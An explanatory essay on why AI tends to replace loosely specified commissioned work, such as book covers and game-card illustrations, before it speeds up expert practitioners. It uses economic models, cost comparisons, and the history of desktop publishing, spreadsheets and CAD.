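# Why AI automates some creative and expert work first: ordering finished work compared with using a professional's tool

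## Ordering a piece of work and making it with a tool

A person who needs a picture, a text or a computer program and cannot make it usually pays someone who can. With artificial intelligence (AI), that person can instead type a description and get back a finished piece of work. Other AI systems help professionals do the work themselves, for instance by suggesting the next line of code to a programmer. Both kinds of system can use the same technology but affect employment quite differently, because a client who can order work from a machine may stop hiring, while a tool still needs a skilled user.

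For decades economists expected computers to take over clerical work and make creative and highly trained people more valuable. Image generators, which turn a written description into a picture, upset that expectation when they reached the public in 2022, and some observers soon forecast that AI would replace artists before programmers. Judging such forecasts requires some knowledge of how people order work from one another. Book covers are a useful example because publishers and designers have written a lot about how they make them.

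### A book cover from brief to invoice

A *commission* is work that a client orders by describing it to someone else, and then checks, sends back for revision and accepts. The description is the *brief*, and the finished work is the *deliverable*. The book designer Zoe Sadokierski explains in *How publishing works* that the brief for a cover gives the format, the production schedule, a blurb and some passages that convey the plot and the writing style.

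Penguin publishes full briefs for its annual cover design competition for beginners. The competition is not paid work, but it follows the publisher's own practice fairly closely. The 2027 brief in Penguin's *Adult fiction category* is for Lisa Jewell's thriller *The Family Upstairs*. Penguin wants a cover that feels "distinctive and contemporary", avoids a literal treatment of the title, attracts new readers and still catches the eye at a reduced size on a screen. Those aims are matters of judgement, while the print requirements, here from the 2026 competition, can be measured. Penguin's *Template jargon buster* gives a front of 129 by 198 millimetres, a spine 20 millimetres wide and 3 millimetres of spare artwork past the edges (the "bleed") in case the printer trims inaccurately. Penguin's *Submission details* call for a PDF at 300 dots per inch in CMYK, the colour system of four-ink printing.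 Someone who can't draw could write such a brief, but it takes knowledge of the book, its likely buyers and the printing process, which several people share in a publishing house.

The designer's training counts most in drafting. In *How do you design a book cover?*, Marianne, a junior designer at the publisher Transworld, describes a couple of days of research and reading, then rough sketches, then talks with the editor. In *The Ins and Outs of Cover Design*, the Penguin Random House creative director Anthony Ramondo (2019) considers four to ten concepts about right for a first presentation. Ten to thirty people from marketing, publicity, editorial and art may attend the meeting, and they see each design both large and as a thumbnail.

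The designer then revises the cover in response to comments. Colleagues tell Ramondo that they like the art in one version and the lettering in another, or that the author's name should be red this time. A person can make such comments without being able to make the changes. Sadokierski considers seven or eight versions a quick job, and once made almost 50 for a single book. At Penguin (2021), a cover goes through at least three meetings and sometimes 20. Since covers take this many versions and meetings, the brief evidently does not settle what the client wants, and clients work out much of it by seeing drafts they dislike.

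Human revisions cost money, and contracts limit them. *How to hire an Illustrator*, from the Finnish illustrators' association Kuvittajat, advises both sides to agree on the number of revisions before work begins. Under the AOI's *Illustrator Commissioner Agreement*, a British template, a client who rejects the work owes 25% of the fee at the rough stage, 50% at the amendment stage and 60% at the final artwork stage. The client has 21 days to object to the final artwork, after which it counts as accepted. Clients therefore pay for a person's failed attempts, but they can discard a machine's bad draft at very little cost, so they don't need to write the brief as carefully.

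Accepting finished work takes a different kind of skill. Most people can see that a cover is dull or its title unreadable, but fewer would notice that the file lacks bleed or that nobody has cleared the rights to a photograph. Those mistakes surface later, at the printer's or in a letter from a lawyer. Small clients order a lot of covers and may have nobody to catch such mistakes, whereas a large publisher has a production department. In early 2026, one client on Freelancer ran a contest, *Elegant Book Cover Design Needed*, for the jacket of a 192-page hardback, with £100 for the winner and nothing for the other entrants.

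### The same kind of job at the designer's screen

To the designer, the work looks more like a long series of small adjustments than a sequence of requests. In *The Art of Illusion*, Friedlander (2010) describes how he built the cover of Joanna Penn's thriller *Pentecost* from 11 layers in the image editor Photoshop. A layer is a transparent sheet that the designer can move, fade or repaint without changing the others.

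The bottom layer was a photograph of archways in a ruined wall, which Friedlander had found on a photo-sharing site under a licence that allowed commercial use. He darkened the top and bottom with black gradients, decided this was not enough, and added a grey one. He then added a column of fire from a scene near the end of the book. He put the title on its own layer so he could move it between layers of flame, smoke and sparks until some passed in front of the letters and some behind. Finally, he flattened the image into one picture, moved it to a page-layout program, added the remaining type and cropped everything to the trim size.

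Each of these steps depends on the one before, and at each one the designer looks, judges and corrects. The software does a lot of calculation, but the designer has to know what a thriller should look like, and an untrained person using the same program would not produce the same cover. The program is a *practitioner's tool*, which means software that a skilled person operates while doing the work.

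However, Friedlander hired a Photoshop artist, Alodia Bautista, to make the column of flame and five more layers of flame, smoke and sparks. He did the rest of the job himself with a tool. Skilled workers often commission a small part of a job in this way.

### Where AI systems fall

An image generator is at the ordering end. It is a *commission-style system*, one that takes a brief and returns finished work, so the user doesn't need the skill to make it, in this case drawing. Chiara Plizzari of Bocconi University says the user now writes a description, waits, and picks the best of several results, instead of looking at a picture and adjusting it step by step. Plizzari adds that some visual ideas are hard to describe, and that what people can easily put into words is more likely to appear.

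Ordering well is itself a skill, and in one experiment professional artists had more of it than laypeople. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) reports how 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople of similar education used the same image generator. Participants looked at a reference picture and wrote short prompts, either to reproduce it or to get something as different from it as possible. Each time, they received four variants and chose one. Software then measured how much the results differed from the original. The artists' copies were closer to it, and their creative images were further from it. The copying result is stronger evidence, because distance is a weak measure of creativity and an irrelevant picture would also score well. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, could already supply much of the artists' skill. When it wrote the prompts, it matched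 the artists at copying and did slightly better on average at the creative task, though it never beat the best humans.

GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, can be used both as a practitioner's tool and to order finished work. GitHub's *Get started* lists "code suggestions" and a "cloud agent" among its features. Code suggestions are the practitioner's tool. They appear while the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores each one. An *agent* carries out a many-step job by itself, using software and files. GitHub calls this one "autonomous and asynchronous", meaning that it works alone while the user does something else. The user orders work by assigning the agent an issue, which is a written description of a fault or a wanted feature. According to GitHub, the agent then changes the code, opens a pull request (a set of proposed changes) and requests a review. GitHub's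 *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* explains that the user can ask for further changes by commenting on the pull request.

A client can give a coding agent a brief, review its draft, ask for revisions and accept the result, as with a freelancer. But reviewing a pull request properly involves reading code, so the client is usually a programmer, whereas the client for a cover need not be a designer. The agent can therefore be of little use to someone who can't program, if they can't tell whether the program is right.

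Photoshop has moved along the scale since Friedlander's flames. Adobe's *Use AI Assisted Editor*, updated in November 2026, describes a simplified mode for editing pictures by written request, with a switch to the full "Pro Editor". Photoshop flattens a layered document when someone moves it into the AI mode, and adds the AI's latest result as one new layer on top when they switch back. Flattening matters to a professional because it turns work in progress, which a designer can still change, into a deliverable. The £100 client on Freelancer wanted the layered source file as well as the print-ready PDF. AOI leaves source files out of the deliverables, and an illustrator can charge extra for them.

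Another Photoshop feature blurs the line further. Hook (2026), in *Photoshop Desktop AI Assistant (Early Beta)*, presents an assistant that makes several edits in a row from a description and leaves each one editable. Someone who types a request may be ordering work or using a tool, depending on who makes the decisions between the request and the result, and on whether the user would have known how to make them. The same product can let a shop owner order an illustration and help an illustrator make one faster.

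### Tasks, jobs and the word "routine"

A *task* is one piece of work, and a *job* is the set of tasks one person is paid to do. Marianne works on around seven covers at a time. Besides drawing and layout, her job includes reading manuscripts, talking to editors and visiting bookshops to see what other designers are doing. *Automation* means that a machine does a task in a person's place, while *augmentation* means that it increases what a person doing the task can produce.

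The same tool can automate one person's task and augment another person's work. If Friedlander had been able to generate the column of fire, the generator would have automated Bautista's task and augmented Friedlander's work. Whether anyone then loses a job depends on what other tasks the job includes, and on how many more covers people order once covers are cheaper.

"Routine" is more confusing, because economists define it differently. In ordinary speech, routine work is common, modestly paid and only has to be good enough for the buyer, like the £100 cover. The word has that meaning here unless otherwise noted. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) instead calls a task routine if machines can do it by "following explicit programmed rules". That includes bookkeeping calculations but not designing a cheap book cover, because nobody can write down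 the rules for it. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque are also not routine in this sense, though most adults do both easily.

### What economists expected before 2022

Autor and colleagues wanted to explain why employers who bought computers also hired more graduates. They divided work into tasks and asked which ones a computer could perform. Computers at the time followed stored instructions, so they could take over only the tasks that someone could specify completely. To explain why computers could not do the rest, Autor and colleagues drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, drivers could not dictate their skill to a programmer, and that skill is different from knowing the theory of how a car works.

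Their model puts this into one equation. Output Q comes from routine tasks (in the economists' sense) and nonroutine tasks:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1

R is human labour in routine tasks, C is computer capital and N is human labour in nonroutine tasks. R and C are added together because the model treats them as perfect substitutes, so when computers get cheaper, the pay for a unit of routine work must fall with their price. Pay for nonroutine work rises, because one more unit of it adds β × ((R + C)/N)^(1−β) to output, and this amount grows as firms buy more C. For example, being able to search precedents quickly makes a lawyer more valuable. People who can do either sort of work therefore move towards nonroutine work.

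American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the prediction well. On a scale where the average job of 1960 stood at 50, nonroutine analytic work had risen to 58.7 by 1998 and nonroutine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, to 62.2, while routine cognitive work had fallen to 44.4. The shifts were largest in the industries that took up computers fastest. The paper's table of predictions lists medical diagnosis, legal writing and forming hypotheses under "strong complementarities", meaning that computers would help the people who did these things. According to the paper, creative tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation. A footnote mentions neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data, as a technology under development that had so far played little part.

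Ten years later, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) made that footnote its main subject. Computers could by then read handwriting and steer cars, and Frey and Osborne argued that with enough data they could automate almost any task outside a few "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation of objects, social intelligence, and creative intelligence. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier on these labels and nine characteristics from a US government database of occupations, including originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk, "perhaps" within a decade or two. This figure is not a forecast of unemployment, because it describes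 what they thought was technically possible and relies on labels that were themselves judgements.

Frey and Osborne rated most arts and media jobs as low risk, along with most science and engineering jobs. Programs had been producing drawings and imitating composers for years, so they did not think novelty was hard for a machine. They thought the obstacle was "stating our creative values sufficiently clearly" for a programmer to encode them, and people disagree about those values anyway. Creative occupations therefore seemed safe for decades. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Frey (2013) advised low-skill workers to train for tasks that need creative and social intelligence, or subtle perception. Yet in the longer study, Frey and Osborne also predicted that algorithms would learn from large databases of code to write programs to a human's specification, and would eventually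 do it better than people. This fairly describes a coding agent, and it seems inconsistent with the low risk they gave to much of engineering.

Learning from examples undermined the case for both expectations. To build an image generator, a programmer supplies a very large number of pictures with captions, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model until it can produce pictures that fit a caption. The programmer does not write rules for light, anatomy or composition. Illustrators' pictures reflect knowledge that they cannot put into words, and the model learns a good part of that knowledge from the pictures. Polanyi's remark is still true of the illustrators, but their inability to explain what they know no longer prevents the task from being automated. Frey and Osborne saw this clearly in translation, where documents that United Nations translators had already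 put into six languages gave software a target to reproduce. They did not extend the point to art, where they still thought that someone would have to define what is good.

The pictures that people choose to make, publish and caption are a rough record of taste, and the client supplies the rest by writing a prompt and picking one of four results. Disagreement about creative values, a serious problem for a program that must judge its own work, is therefore a much smaller problem when the user judges it. Publishers and cover designers have always divided the work this way, and the client still needs at least enough of an eye to tell a good cover from a bad one.

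## The 2022 argument: why artists would be replaced before programmers

Several people in and around the AI industry made the 2022 forecast that artists would lose work to machines before programmers did.

### Two statements from the industry

In April 2022, when OpenAI first showed its image generator DALL·E 2, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared it with GitHub Copilot in a short post titled *DALL•E 2*. Copilot, which at the time only suggested code, made programmers more productive but was "very far from being able to create a full program", whereas DALL·E 2 could both help artists and produce a "complete work". Altman thought this might be an early example of AI's effect on the labour market. He expected AI to create many jobs and make some existing ones "not very relevant". He also recalled that ten years earlier most people had expected AI to take over physical labour first, then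 cognitive work, and creative work last if at all, but the order now looked reversed.

Altman did not explain why a machine could finish a picture but not a program. That November, Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) offered a reason in *Art Isn’t Dead, It’s Just Machine-Generated*. A program has to be correct, so a person must check the AI's code, which they thought took nearly as much effort as writing it. They cited a study of security-sensitive programming tasks in which 40% of the AI's code contained vulnerabilities. Programmers could therefore accept only as much code as they could check, and studies put the productivity gain from Copilot at a factor of two or less. By some estimates, the move from assembly language to C decades earlier had brought a larger gain. A picture usually has no strict standard of correctness, and a user could type a prompt and choose from a dozen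 results in under a minute.

Appenzeller and colleagues also estimated that if a person could make a custom image in an hour for $10, a generator that used $0.001 of computing was 10,000 times cheaper. That figure leaves out the minute the user spends. At $50 an hour, that minute costs 83 cents, which makes the generator only about 12 times cheaper. They added that most real commissions take days or weeks and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

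The other argument was that recombining existing art might be enough for most pictures people want, while new software needs parts that no earlier software contains. This is less convincing, because much commissioned software, such as booking forms and online shops, is also a variation on what already exists.

OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) both had a commercial interest in the forecast. OpenAI was offering AI for both code and images. Appenzeller and colleagues worked for Andreessen Horowitz and addressed their essay to technology founders, whose companies such firms fund. The firm later backed the image-generator company Ideogram from its first funding round, according to *Investing in Ideogram* (Casado and Li, 2024). Martin Casado also co-wrote the 2022 essay. The reasoning can still be sound, but the cost figures are an investor's best case. The comparison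 with Copilot is also out of date, since Copilot now includes an agent that takes on whole issues.

### The argument in steps

Neither text sets the argument out in full. With an added step about experts, which the a16z essay only touches on, it runs as follows:

1. An image generator returns a finished picture from a description. The coding assistants of 2022 returned pieces of code that a programmer had to check and assemble.
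2. People who can order finished work from a machine don't need the skill to make it, and don't need to hire someone who has that skill.
3. Buyers of ordinary pictures can see whether a picture is good enough, and a fault they miss does little harm. Buyers of programs often can't tell, and a fault they miss can do a lot of harm.
4. A generated picture costs much less than a commissioned one, even after adding the buyer's own time.
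5. An expert who uses the same system as a tool can speed up only some parts of the job, and only where the expert can control the result closely enough.

Therefore AI will replace ordinary commissioned pictures before it makes professional artists much faster, and before it replaces programmers.

The evidence for the step about experts was weak in 2022. Appenzeller and colleagues quote Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai, who found that OpenAI's coding model wrote average code. Turning it into code he liked and knew to be correct was "much slower than just writing it from scratch", at least in languages he knew well. A less demanding user might have kept the code as it was.

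### A hundred card illustrations

Davis Kingsley (2022), in *AI art isn't "about to shake things up". It's already here*, gave a more detailed example by working out the cost of illustrating a new set of cards for a game such as *Magic: The Gathering*. Kingsley played such games competitively and had helped test and develop some. A set can need 100 or more illustrations, and Kingsley put the usual price at $200 to $1,000 each, or at least $20,000 in total. A subscription to the image generator Midjourney cost $30 a month, plus $20 to keep the pictures private. If one month was long enough to make all the art, the cost would fall from $20,000 to $50, a factor of 400.

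Kingsley admitted that Midjourney did some things badly, especially pictures with text in them, but was willing to choose different subjects to avoid its weaknesses. A client who adapts the brief in this way can start using an image generator earlier than a test with fixed briefs would suggest.

The factor of 400 compares an artist's full price with the price of a subscription. A commenter on the post, Raemon, objected that someone with a good eye still has to make the pictures with Midjourney. Raemon guessed that an average picture took about half an hour, including failed prompts and interruptions, and had sometimes spent hours trying to get a particular look. By this estimate, AI cut the cost of art by a factor of 10 to 20, which Raemon still considered enough to change the industry.

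Kingsley replied that human commissions take up the client's time too. The client has to look at sketches and send them back, and after each delay has to return to a job they had put aside. Raemon thought this was reasonable, but still felt that much of the work with a generator was closer to making art than to directing it. If so, clients who switch to a generator take over part of the artist's job.

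If the client's time is worth $50 an hour and each of the 100 pictures takes half an hour, that time costs $2,500, and the subscription brings the total to $2,550. That is about an eighth of the $20,000 that human illustrators would charge. If each human commission also takes half an hour of the client's time, hiring illustrators costs $22,500, almost nine times as much as using the machine. If the illustrators charge $1,000 a picture, it costs about 40 times as much.

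These results depend heavily on the half hour, which was one person's guess. Against a $200 illustration, the saving disappears once the client spends about four hours on each picture. Some early users spent at least that long. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023) describes how Jason Allen made a Midjourney picture that won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He reported entering prompts and revisions at least 624 times, then repairing flaws in Photoshop. At a minute per attempt, the prompting alone would have taken more than ten hours and cost $520. Jill Walker Rettberg's *DALL-E and human-AI assemblages* explains that the designer Karen X. Cheng spent hours trying out prompts for a DALL·E 2 cover that *Cosmopolitan* advertised as one that "only took 20 seconds to make". A competition entry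 and a magazine cover have to meet a higher standard than most card illustrations, so half an hour may still have been realistic for Kingsley's set.

Another commenter, Bezzi, doubted that AI could illustrate *Magic* itself, because the cards in a set have to fit together and the briefs leave some requirements unstated. For example, if a brief names Rakdos, one of the game's factions, the artist has to know to use black and red and possibly include the faction's emblem.

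The game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, has released some of its briefs, and they vary a lot in how much they specify. In *Ultimate Masters Art Descriptions*, the brief for "Through the Breach" calls for an image close to an earlier illustration, but with more lightning, because the card is now a red spell, and with a particular character, very small, in the foreground, facing away with a glowing sword raised. The brief for "Slippery Bogle" describes a slimy creature half a metre tall and leaves most of its anatomy to the artist. A generator in 2022 could probably have produced an acceptable bogle, but it would have had trouble putting the right character in the right place.

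Bezzi expected AI to do a "terrible job" on *Magic* cards and a better one for a new game, which has no established characters or symbols to respect. One commenter, gbear605, would still have paid an artist, because a small change to a DALL·E 2 prompt could change the style of the whole picture. Another, gwern, answered that people were already using a different generator, Stable Diffusion, to apply one style to many images. The disagreement was partly about how soon image generators would improve, but Bezzi's point also applies to better ones, because the more a client needs one particular picture, the more time the client spends describing it and rejecting others.

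### The client's choice

Kingsley and Raemon were arguing over the terms of a single comparison. For a client who wants to spend as little as possible, ordering from the machine makes sense when

M + w × (t₁ + t₂) + q × L < H + w × t₃

M is the price of using the machine, and H is the price of hiring a human. The client's time is worth w an hour. Prompting takes t₁ hours, checking takes t₂, and briefing a human, including commenting on drafts, takes t₃. Humans also make mistakes, so q is the extra probability that a fault gets past the client when the client uses the machine, and L is what that fault costs.

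In Kingsley's example, a picture made with the machine costs $25.50, including $25 for half an hour of the client's time, while the illustrator costs $200. If one machine-made picture in four had a fault that later cost $500, the average cost would rise by $125 to $150.50, which is still less than the illustrator.

Suppose instead that a freelancer charges $500 for a small program that takes ten hours to write. If a programmer needs nine hours at $50 an hour to check the AI's version, the client saves at most $50. Skipping the check saves up to $500 but leaves the client with the risk of faults. If the chance of a serious fault is 40%, the unchecked program is cheaper on average than the freelancer's only if such a fault costs less than $1,250, and a leak of customers' data could easily cost more.

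Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the point at which checking is worth the time. In Lijo's model, a draft contains at most one important fault, and further checking makes it steadily less likely that the fault remains hidden. Someone who wants to lose as little time as possible should check when the share of faulty drafts is higher than

κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average time to find a fault, R is the time to repair it, and c is the time lost if nobody notices it. Lijo's example uses 5 minutes to find a fault, 10 minutes to repair it and 600 minutes lost if it is missed. Checking then saves time if more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. If a missed fault wastes only 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 50%, so a buyer of cheap pictures is right to give them only a quick look.

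This makes the a16z argument about correctness more precise and shows that the dividing line is not between art and code. A logo that infringes a trademark can be very expensive, while a fault in a script that someone runs once may cost almost nothing. For a client who can't read code, κ is enormous and checking is pointless, so the client has to accept the risk, pay someone else to check, or hire a programmer to do the work instead.

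Even when an expert does the checking, it can use up most of the time the machine saves. *GDPval* (2025), from OpenAI, compares AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from their own occupations. The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Counting only generation time, GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a person, but its work beat the human's only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews each attempt and redoes the ones that lose, the process is only 1.12 times faster than a person working without the model. Lijo points out that with that much reviewing, even a perfect model would make it only about 3.6 times faster.

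*GDPval* applies a stricter test than most buyers of routine work do, because it counts usable work as a failure if the professional's was better. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing attempts, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". At that rate, a client who only wants something usable would reject roughly 18% of all the results, and the gain would be about 2.2. Models also improved soon afterwards. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* reports that GPT-5.2 tied or beat the experts 72% of the time, which by the original method gives a gain of about 1.8 if reviewing takes as long as before. None of these figures accounts for the harm from faults that the reviewer misses.

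Clients who make this comparison may switch suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. The gain or loss from handing over the task is proportional to how often the worker does so, which means the best choice is almost always to hand it over every time or never. A slight improvement in the AI, or in the worker's ability to spot its errors, can reverse the decision. The same logic applies to a client choosing between a machine and a freelancer for one type of job. A whole market can still change gradually, because clients differ in how much they value their time and how much they would lose from a fault.

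### The expert's gain from a tool

An expert who uses AI as a tool still has to do the rest of the job. If the tool speeds up a share s of the working time by a factor of k, the whole job gets faster by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

When a tool speeds up only part of a job, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole job gets. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a book cover takes a designer ten hours, six of them spent on drafting. A tool that makes drafting five times faster cuts those six hours to 1.2, but reading the manuscript, talking to the editor and preparing the files still take four. The cover now takes 5.2 hours, so the designer works 1.9 times as fast. Even if the tool drafted instantly, the designer would work only 2.5 times as fast.

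The share s depends on how much control the designer has over the picture. If the generator changes the face whenever the designer asks for a different hand, the designer may be able to use it only for backgrounds and early ideas. If that covers one hour of the ten, s is 0.1, and the same fivefold speedup makes the designer only 1.09 times as fast overall. An even faster generator could raise that to at most 1.11. A way to change one part of the picture and keep the rest would help much more, because the designer could then use the generator for more of the job.

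The formula leaves out the time the designer spends prompting, waiting and rejecting results. In the case with poor control, adding one hour for these steps brings the job to 10.2 hours, slightly longer than without the tool. Howard describes the same problem in complaining about average code.

The card client's costs fell by a factor of about eight, while a designer using the same generator might work only 9% faster. Cost and speed are different measures, but the client still benefits much more. It would accept any of many pictures, so poor control over the output matters less, and it can skip the meetings and layered files. A publisher that still wants control, meetings and layered files needs someone to provide them. Under Amdahl's law, that person's overall speedup is limited because the generator speeds up only part of the work.

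### What would confirm or refute it

If the argument is right, cheap commissions with loose briefs would decline first. Small game developers and self-published authors would switch to generated pictures before the makers of *Magic* or a large publisher did. Professional artists would work only a little faster at first, and would gain more speed as the tools gave them finer control.

The forecast for programming depends on how long code takes to check and how likely a check is to miss a fault. Automated tests, or a second AI system that finds faults, reduce both. Finished programs should then become worth ordering from a machine, however hard they are to write. Two of the 2022 authors, Appenzeller and Li, have since described some of this change. In *The Trillion Dollar AI Software Development Stack* (2025), they call software development the first "huge market" for generative AI and explain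 that coding agents often run automated tests on their own work. Fast progress in coding counts against the 2022 claim that artists would be replaced "long before" programmers, but it fits the reasoning about checking that led to the claim.

The reasoning itself would be weakened if clients kept commissioning ordinary pictures at the old prices for years after good generators became cheap and well known. It would also be weakened if professionals became several times faster while their clients kept hiring as before, or if machines took over commissions with exact briefs, where mistakes would have serious consequences, and left the loosely specified, cheap ones to people.

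Kingsley's calculation doesn't settle the question, because it shows what a client could save, not what clients did. The commenter benjamincosman made this objection in 2022 and listed effects that would be convincing: a large shift in commission prices, artists losing their jobs, or a major project moving its art budget to AI. The number of pictures people generate is much weaker evidence. Most people who generate a picture for a birthday card would never have paid an illustrator $200, so their pictures take no work from illustrators.

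## Desktop publishing, spreadsheets and computer-aided design: what earlier professional software did

A professional's tool can also eliminate jobs, though usually not the professional's own. Professionals order some work from other people. An architect hands sketches to a drafter, for example, and accountants used to hand columns of figures to clerks. If software lets professionals do this work themselves, they may stop ordering it. Three kinds of software that spread through American offices in the 1980s had this effect. For decades, the US government has counted many of the jobs held by these professionals and by the people who did work for them.

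### Desktop publishing

*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) describes how graphic designers once drew a layout and sent it to typesetters and compositors, who set the text and pasted up the page. The designer marked changes on the result and sent it back for correction. The layout served as the brief for a commission, but the client was a professional who could tell good typesetting from bad.

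Desktop publishing software put the page on the designer's own screen, so the designer could move a headline and see the result at once. In Bessen's account, this is why designers took over the composing. The software also saved money. A New York advertising agency cut its typesetting costs by $100,000 in its first year of using it, according to the trade magazine Printing Impressions.

Bessen developed some of the early software. According to Boston University's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020), demand for traditional typesetting then fell sharply while demand for graphic design grew, and many typesetters learned to use computers and became desktop publishers.

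The typesetters were losing work while the printing industry was growing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Manufacturing* (2025) puts employment in printing at 801,600 in 1987 and 887,100 in 1998. WhatTheyThink's *Desktop Publishing's Legacy*, a trade press article, reports that the shops that set type and made plates for printers had 70,000 employees in 1987 and 25,000 when the article was written. By then, printing as a whole had also shrunk.

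The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts typesetters among "prepress" workers, who prepare material for the press. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* gives 89,370 prepress workers and a median wage of $14.98 an hour. By 2025 the Bureau counted 24,700, with median pay of $48,690 a year, or about $23.40 an hour. Median pay had risen by 56%, less than consumer prices did.

Designers' software explains only part of this later fall. The Bureau's industry guide *Printing* also cites imports of printed material and the spread of the internet. The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction, because official counts disagree. For 2006, the Bureau's handbook entry *Prepress Technicians and Workers* gives 71,000 prepress technicians and another 48,000 "job printers", some of whom also ran the presses. A different official series, *Employed full time* (2026), gives only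 33,000 full-time employees in prepress work that year. Part-timers cannot account for the gap, since they made up only 12% of the occupation.

Desktop publishing, the occupation that had taken in many typesetters, then declined as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 32,000 desktop publishers in 2006 and reported that people in other occupations were learning to do the work. The figure was 26,400 in 2008. In *Desktop Publishers*, the Bureau puts the 2025 figure at 4,600 and expects graphic designers, web designers and editors to take over still more of the work. A typesetter who retrained in 1988 may have had a good twenty years of work in the occupation, but someone who entered it in 2006 probably did not.

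Bessen finds that the number of graphic designers grew as the number of typesetters fell. Graphic designers' median pay in 2025 was $62,960, compared with $55,290 for desktop publishers. However, according to a passage quoted by the economist Arnold Kling, pay had risen strongly for the top 10% of designers but not for the average designer, because only some had mastered the new technology.

### Spreadsheets and accounting software

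Spreadsheets used to be sheets of paper. The totals from several sheets fed into a larger one, so a single change could mean hours of work with a pencil, an eraser and a desk calculator, according to an account reproduced in Naughton's *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?*. VisiCalc, which Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released in late 1979, recalculated automatically.

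The first registered owner of the spreadsheet program VisiCalc was an accountant, Allen Sneider. According to a Planet Money radio report carried by WFAE (2015), the program did in seconds what had taken a person a whole day. Clients began asking their accountants for more, such as what would happen if they hired more staff or changed their prices. These questions had been too expensive to ask when each answer took a day.

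Other accounting software took over different steps. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) describes how computers gradually absorbed much of the clerks' work, which included recording transactions, reconciling bank statements and finding discrepancies. Clerks often ran this software themselves, so some of their jobs disappeared because fewer clerks could do the same bookkeeping. Others disappeared because accountants no longer needed anyone to do their calculations. Employment figures can't show how many jobs were lost for each reason.

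Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell by almost a third, from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Autor and Thompson attribute both changes to software that removed the simpler tasks and left the ones needing more training, though they accept that employers may have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. The 2018 average covers only people who were still clerks, so it leaves out anyone who had lost such a job and found a worse one.

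Planet Money counted 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* repeats these figures. The gain is larger than the loss, but the new accountants were not necessarily former clerks, and a clerk needed more than a copy of VisiCalc to become an accountant.

The spreadsheet did not create all 600,000 jobs either. There were already 882,000 accountants and auditors in 1984, and government economists expected that number to grow 35% by 1995, compared with 15% for all occupations combined. Silvestri and Lukasiewicz (1985), who report these figures in *Occupational employment projections*, warn that one cause can rarely explain a change in an occupation's size. They expected word processors to reduce typists' share of the workforce in almost every industry, but expected many industries to grow enough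 to employ more typists anyway.

Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter, in *Technological Investment and Accounting*, find that corporate investment in software is associated with slower growth in jobs and pay for accounting graduates than for other business graduates, especially those who studied finance. Older workers did worse, and accounting graduates who had also studied technology did better. These findings compare groups of graduates, so the number of accountants could still have grown, but they suggest that software eventually began doing some of the accountants' own tasks.

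### Computer-aided design

Drafters turn the sketches and calculations of engineers and architects into exact technical drawings. Computer-aided design (CAD), which moved the drawing from paper to a screen, did not at first eliminate their jobs, though many people had expected it to. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technologists and Technicians, Except Health* (1992) counted 326,000 drafters in 1990 and found that most workplaces with CAD had not cut drafting jobs.

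The Bureau called the productivity gains "relatively modest". A first drawing took almost as long on a computer as by hand. CAD saved time on variations, but people asked for more of them once they were easy to make. The person at the computer still needed to know everything a drafter knew, although some in the field had expected CAD operator to become a new occupation. At this stage, CAD was the drafters' own tool, and it augmented their work much as the optimists would have predicted.

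Later, engineers and architects began to use CAD themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drafters*, updated in August 2026, explains that CAD and building information modelling, in which everyone on a project works from a shared digital model of the building, let them do many tasks that drafters once did. The number of drafters had fallen to 253,000 by 2006 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2008) and to 180,200 by 2025, 45% fewer than in 1990.

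Computer-aided design may not explain all of the decline in drafting jobs. Athens Technical College's *Drafting Technology* reprints the Bureau's count of 251,900 drafters for 2008, and another edition of the same page gives 199,800 for 2012. More than a third of the loss since 1990 therefore came in four years that included a deep recession, when firms designed fewer buildings. However, a temporary slump does not explain why the number was even lower in 2025. Offshoring may explain some of the decline. Bessen points out that firms can outsource routine work or send it abroad more easily than other work, and a drawing stored as a file is easy to send.

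For drafters who kept their jobs, median pay rose slightly faster than consumer prices, from about $25,900 in 1990 (for those who worked full time all year) to $68,090 in 2025. The Bureau expects 1% more drafters by 2035, with growth in architectural and civil drafting and decline in mechanical drafting.

CAD's effect on the experts is harder to determine. In 1984 there were 1.331 million engineers and 93,000 architects, and Silvestri and Lukasiewicz expected 480,000 more engineers by 1995. But they expected 206,000 of those to be electrical and electronics engineers, for whom the growth of the electronics industry probably mattered far more than faster drawing.

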